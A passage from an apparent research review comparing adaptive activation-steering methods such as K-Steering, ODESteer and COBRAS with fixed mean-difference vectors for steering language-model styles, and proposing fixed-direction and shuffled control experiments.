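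This measure probably favours K-Steering, because the evaluating classifier had the same architecture and training procedure as the one K-Steering uses to steer. Oozeer and colleagues trained the evaluating classifier on different data and at a different layer, but both classifiers may still respond to features that make little difference to a reader.

The advantage was smaller when a language model judged the text. For 15 combinations of model, dataset and number of targets, Oozeer and colleagues chose the styles where the gap between the methods, as measured by the classifier, was largest. The judge rated K-Steering higher in 10 of the 15, with an average score of 0.30 against 0.26. If the two methods were equally good, K-Steering would be rated higher in at least 10 of the 15 about 15% of the time.

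Choosing a fixed vector is another problem when there are several targets. Oozeer and colleagues averaged the vectors for the individual styles, which can weaken each one. One could instead collect texts that show both styles and compute a single mean difference from them. That vector would also be fixed, but using it wouldn't require assuming that the effects of the two styles add up.

The advantage disappeared when both methods steered every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, where Oozeer and colleagues report "no clear winner". On six pairs of debating styles, K-Steering scored higher than the mean difference on two, lower on two and the same on two. Its average was 0.75, against 0.78 for the mean difference.

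Results for removing a style were also mixed. K-Steering's reflection did better on six of ten debating styles, but a fixed direction did better on five of six tones and tied on the sixth. Besides using a different direction, K-Steering reversed the activation's component along that direction, whereas the fixed-direction baseline removed it. The reflection therefore moved the activation twice as far for a component of the same size.

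### The missing comparison

The decisive test would compare an adaptive method with a fixed version of itself. For ODESteer, a researcher could compute the unit gradient at every negative training activation, average these gradients and rescale the average to unit length. Steering every activation along this direction would remove the adaptation while keeping the classifier, penalty, layer and step length the same. For a method with variable strength, the fixed version should move each activation as far as the adaptive version does.

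A shuffled control would also be useful. It would steer each activation along the gradient computed at another, randomly chosen activation, so the directions would be as varied as in the adaptive method but would not match the activations. If the adaptive method beat both controls, the likely reason would be the match between activation and direction.

The equal-weights version of COBRAS is the closest existing control, and it performs only slightly worse than the full method in Llama. But COBRAS's kernel is so wide that the full method adapts only weakly, so this result doesn't show how much a more strongly adaptive method could achieve.

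The comparison should also include the mean difference. Every method should be tuned on separate validation data and compared at the same level of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did for fixed directions. Reporting the angles between the adaptive directions and their average would help explain the result. If all the directions are within 10 degrees of the average, a small step along the average raises the estimated log-density ratio at least 98% as much as an equally long step along the gradient, so adapting the direction would gain almost nothing by that measure.

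The comparison also depends on the choice of behaviours. Braun's 36 datasets would suit it because they range from easy to hard to steer with a fixed vector. If adaptation solves the problem he describes, its advantage should be largest in datasets where the pair differences vary most in direction and the starting activation predicts that variation.
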